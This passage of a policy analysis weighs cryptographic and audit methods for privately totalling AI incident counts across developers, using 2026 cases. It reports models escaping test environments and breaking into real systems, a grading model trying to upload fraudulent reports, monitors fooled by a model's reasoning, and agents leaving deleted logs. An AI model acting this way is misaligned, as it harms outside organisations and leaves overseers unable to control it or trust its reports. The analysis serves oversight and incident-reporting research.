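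A variant of *Prio* lets the servers test a hidden number against a rule that depends on their own secrets, and learn only whether the number passes. Suppose a contractor that tests models for several developers knows of three incidents at one of them. It could supply 3 as a secret lower limit, and the servers would reject any smaller count from that developer. The servers would have to allow only one attempt, or the developer could raise its count until it passed. The variant protects the data only if the servers follow the protocol.

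### Commitments that an auditor can open

A commitment lets a developer fix its number now and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. In a widely used scheme by Torben Pedersen, everyone agrees on a large prime p and two other numbers, g and h. To commit to a count x, a developer picks a random number r and publishes

c = g^x × h^r (mod p).

The random r hides x completely. The developer could open c as a different count only by solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve for numbers this large.

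These commitments also fit together with the published total. Multiplying all six gives

g^(3+0+12+5+1+20) × h^R = g^41 × h^R,

where R is the sum of the six random numbers. The developers can compute R by MPC along with the total and publish both, and anyone can then check that 41 is the sum of the committed counts. If F committed to 20 but entered 5, the check would fail.

Each developer would sign its commitment so that it couldn't later deny having made it. An auditor could then visit F, have it open the commitment and compare the count with F's incident log. If the auditor visited one randomly chosen developer a year, a developer that under-reported every year would have a 60% chance of a visit within five years. But the auditor would find nothing wrong if F had also left the 15 incidents out of its log.

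### Counting from the transcripts

The developers could close that gap by taking their counts from transcripts, the complete records of what a model did in each test. Test software inside an enclave would sign and number every transcript as it was made, so that a missing number would reveal a deletion. An agreed program would then count the incidents. This would prove that a particular program had produced the count from particular transcripts, but not that the program had recognised every incident or that the developer had run all its tests on the logged system.

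Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that failing to recognise incidents is a serious problem. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three cases of Claude entering outside organisations' systems. The AI agents doing the search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The original count was therefore a quarter too low, even though the company had looked hard and published the result.

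The model under test can also mislead the software that does the counting. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model at OpenAI that graded other models' work and tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. An enclave could attest that such a grader had run exactly as agreed, even if its reports were fraudulent.

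Sometimes there is no record to count. El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة* reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, traced OpenAI's agents through public data and found that some of the agents' methods had left logs deleted or inaccessible.

### Independent audits of developers

An auditor with access to staff and internal records can check things that no protocol can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for such audits. It describes the lowest as the best of current practice. It recommends the second, which uses more private information and relies less on what the company says, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors can rule out deception that would change their conclusions only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now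 an audit can make it riskier for a company to report a false count but can't rule one out.

Even the prospect of outside scrutiny can improve a count. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, before METR began investigating. Their agreement, which runs for eight weeks at first, lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

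| Remedy | What it establishes about F's count | How F could still under-report |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | It lies between 0 and 200 | Enter 5 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | F followed the protocol after choosing its input | Enter 5 |
| Signed commitment | The auditor sees the number that went into the total | Keep incidents out of the log |
| Count from attested transcripts | An agreed program counted signed records | Run some tests elsewhere, or rely on the program to miss cases |
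| Independent audit | The count agrees with the records and staff the auditor consulted | Deceive the auditor |

### One contractor and four disclosures

Even honest developers can report numbers that shouldn't be added together. Four developers had the same problem in 2026 when Irregular, an Israeli security company, tested their models' hacking skills. The tests used fictional targets and should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some connected, and models broke into real systems. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed in August, and Google confirmed its own on 18 September. Irregular says all the breaches were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

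The table counts these events in several ways. It leaves out other incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

| Unit | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, as the company described them | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Test runs | 7 | 3 | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 12 |
| Models | 4 | Apparently 1 | 1 | At least 1 | At least 7 |
| Outside organisations | 3, plus any in the fourth incident | 3 | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
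| Contractor's faults | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the incidents row mixes two counting rules. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same company as one incident. Google counted three incidents, one for each company its model entered, although Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes them as runs of a single test. If the rule were one incident per test scenario, Google's figure would fall to 1 and the total to 7.

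Nobody can tell from the disclosures how many organisations were affected. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (2026) each describe a fictional target whose name matched a real company or website. None of them names the company or website, so the three reports could involve different victims or the same one.

The unit makes even more difference to OpenAI's wider record. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, Forlini reports. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, while Asymmetric Security counted 55 whose data the agents had accessed. OpenAI says a notification doesn't mean that a model accessed private information or breached a system. All these figures could be accurate, and a protocol would accept any of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer,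 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website, which a developer could enter as 1 incident or as 20.

Rates have the same problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's original figures come to 6 runs in 141,006, a rate about 1,900 times lower. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this comparison is weak evidence of whose models are safer. Dividing Anthropic's seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in its later search would make its rate thousands of times lower again.

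### What counts as an incident

Engadget reports that Google told the Wall Street Journal its three break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure because they had harmed nobody. Google also didn't consider them misalignment, because the model stopped each time it realised the system was real. Under a definition that required harm, Google could honestly have entered 0. Anthropic initially called its cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a fuller investigation, it blamed reckless behaviour and biased reasoning as well. If the developers had been counting incidents by cause, Anthropic's entry would have changed within weeks.

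Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They define incidents as events that caused harm or could have, and "issues" as the underlying conditions that make incidents possible. Under these definitions, Irregular's misconfiguration is one issue and the break-ins are the incidents, so developers could publish both counts without confusing them.

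Three US federal agencies have since offered a narrower term, "control incident". Their October 2026 guidance defines it as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on their task or human oversight of it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It isn't clear whether the Irregular cases qualify. The testers had told the models to break into a company, and the models broke into a real company with the same name, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether that action was instructed.

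Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI had said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers only OpenAI. Legal reporting thresholds also differ. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU about it.

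Before computing a total, the developers should therefore agree on written rules and try them on old cases. Each could independently classify the same 20 public incidents, and they could compare answers openly, since nothing in them would be secret. If one developer counted 9 and another 16, they would know how much of any difference in their private counts might come from applying the definition differently.

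### Who reports, and how often

Developers don't always find incidents themselves. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, while Anthropic found its first three itself and told Irregular. The UK institute identified 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests, and OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them. In one of those, the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Both developers could count that event, or each could leave it for the other to count. Anthropic's count of four excludes an incident that the institute reported involving Claude Mythos 5.

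If contractors did the reporting, Irregular could report its misconfiguration once, as a single incident that affected four developers. But contractors don't see the tests that developers run internally, so their reports would leave out the Hugging Face break-in. They also depend on the developers for business.

Having both report would improve coverage but create duplicates. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Officials who can read the reports can merge the duplicates and keep the extra detail, but servers that receive only secret shares of a count can't do either.

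A workable rule might be that each developer counts the events its own models caused, whoever found them, and whoever discovers an event gives it a reference number. The developers would attach these numbers to their private lists. Irregular could also number the misconfiguration, and private set intersection, which needs exact matches, would then show that the number was on four lists. A careless or dishonest developer could still leave a number off its list, but someone else would have a record of the event. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four developers losing control of their models is a very different story from one supplier misconfiguring a test. A total of nine, reported without that context, would suggest that four developers had lost control.

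### Combining six probabilities

Private risk estimates raise a problem that better definitions can't solve. Suppose each of the six developers puts the chance that its own models will cause a catastrophe next year at 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^6 = 5.9%.

If all six risks come from a single shared cause, so that either every developer has a catastrophe or none does, the combined probability is 1%. The six private inputs are the same in both cases. In general, the combined probability lies between the largest estimate and the sum of all the estimates, which here is between 1% and 6%.

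The calculation is easy to do privately. Each developer submits −ln(1 − p), where p is its estimate, and the protocol only has to add the submissions. The six values sum to 0.0603, and 1 − e^(−0.0603) is 5.9%. But the formula assumes independence, and anyone who read only the result would have no reason to suspect that.

| Source of each developer's 1% risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Over ten similar years |
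|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own | 5.9% | 45% |
| Half its own, half shared by all six | 3.5% | 30% |
| Entirely shared | 1% | 10% |

The 2026 incidents best fit the middle of the table. One contractor's mistake exposed four developers at once, so treating their risks as independent would be hard to defend. But the break-in at Hugging Face involved only OpenAI. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* describes how the models responsible got out through a previously unknown software flaw during one of the company's internal tests.

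Each developer could submit one risk estimate for an agreed list of shared causes, such as a common contractor or cloud provider, and another for all other causes. The protocol would take the median of the shared-cause estimates and combine the others as independent risks. This would still miss any shared cause that nobody had thought to list. Before July 2026, for example, few people would have listed a testing company's network settings.

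The question must also specify which developers' AI the estimate covers. If some developers estimated the risk from the whole industry, the formula would count the same risk several times. One careless answer can also dominate the combined figure. If five developers said 0.1% and the sixth said 20%, the combined figure would be 20.4%, and nobody could check how carefully the sixth had made its estimate.

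### Whether anonymity makes developers more honest

Nobody can use an anonymous total to blame a particular company. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely both teach people about safety and hold companies responsible, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine won't volunteer a report. Not even the people running the computation can trace a count to F, so F has less reason to understate it.

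But anonymity also removes a developer's reward for looking for incidents. Searching is expensive. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI has been working through about 50 petabytes of data. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident. A developer that never looks can truthfully enter 0, while its rivals pay for the searches that make the total meaningful. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them".

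The developers could publish the number of them that had searched for incidents beside the total. They would agree on a minimum search, such as checking every test run in which a model could have reached the internet, and each would submit a 1 if it had done the search and a 0 if not. A result of "41 incidents, with four of six developers having searched" would be much more informative than 41 alone. It would also be easier for an auditor to confirm that a search took place than that a count was complete.

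Public disclosures would help expose very low figures. If four companies had already announced nine incidents that met the agreed definition and the private total came to seven, at least one input would have to be wrong. A developer with a long public record of incidents might be tempted to overcount, because a high industry total would make its own record look more ordinary.

Anonymity has another drawback, because named and detailed disclosures prompt other companies to search. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement and started its review two days later. It couldn't have learned from a rise in an anonymous total which tests to check. Google, however, knew about its cases from late July and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal's report in September. It might have entered them in an anonymous count sooner, since that would have drawn no press coverage,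 but only if the agreed definition included break-ins that did no harm.
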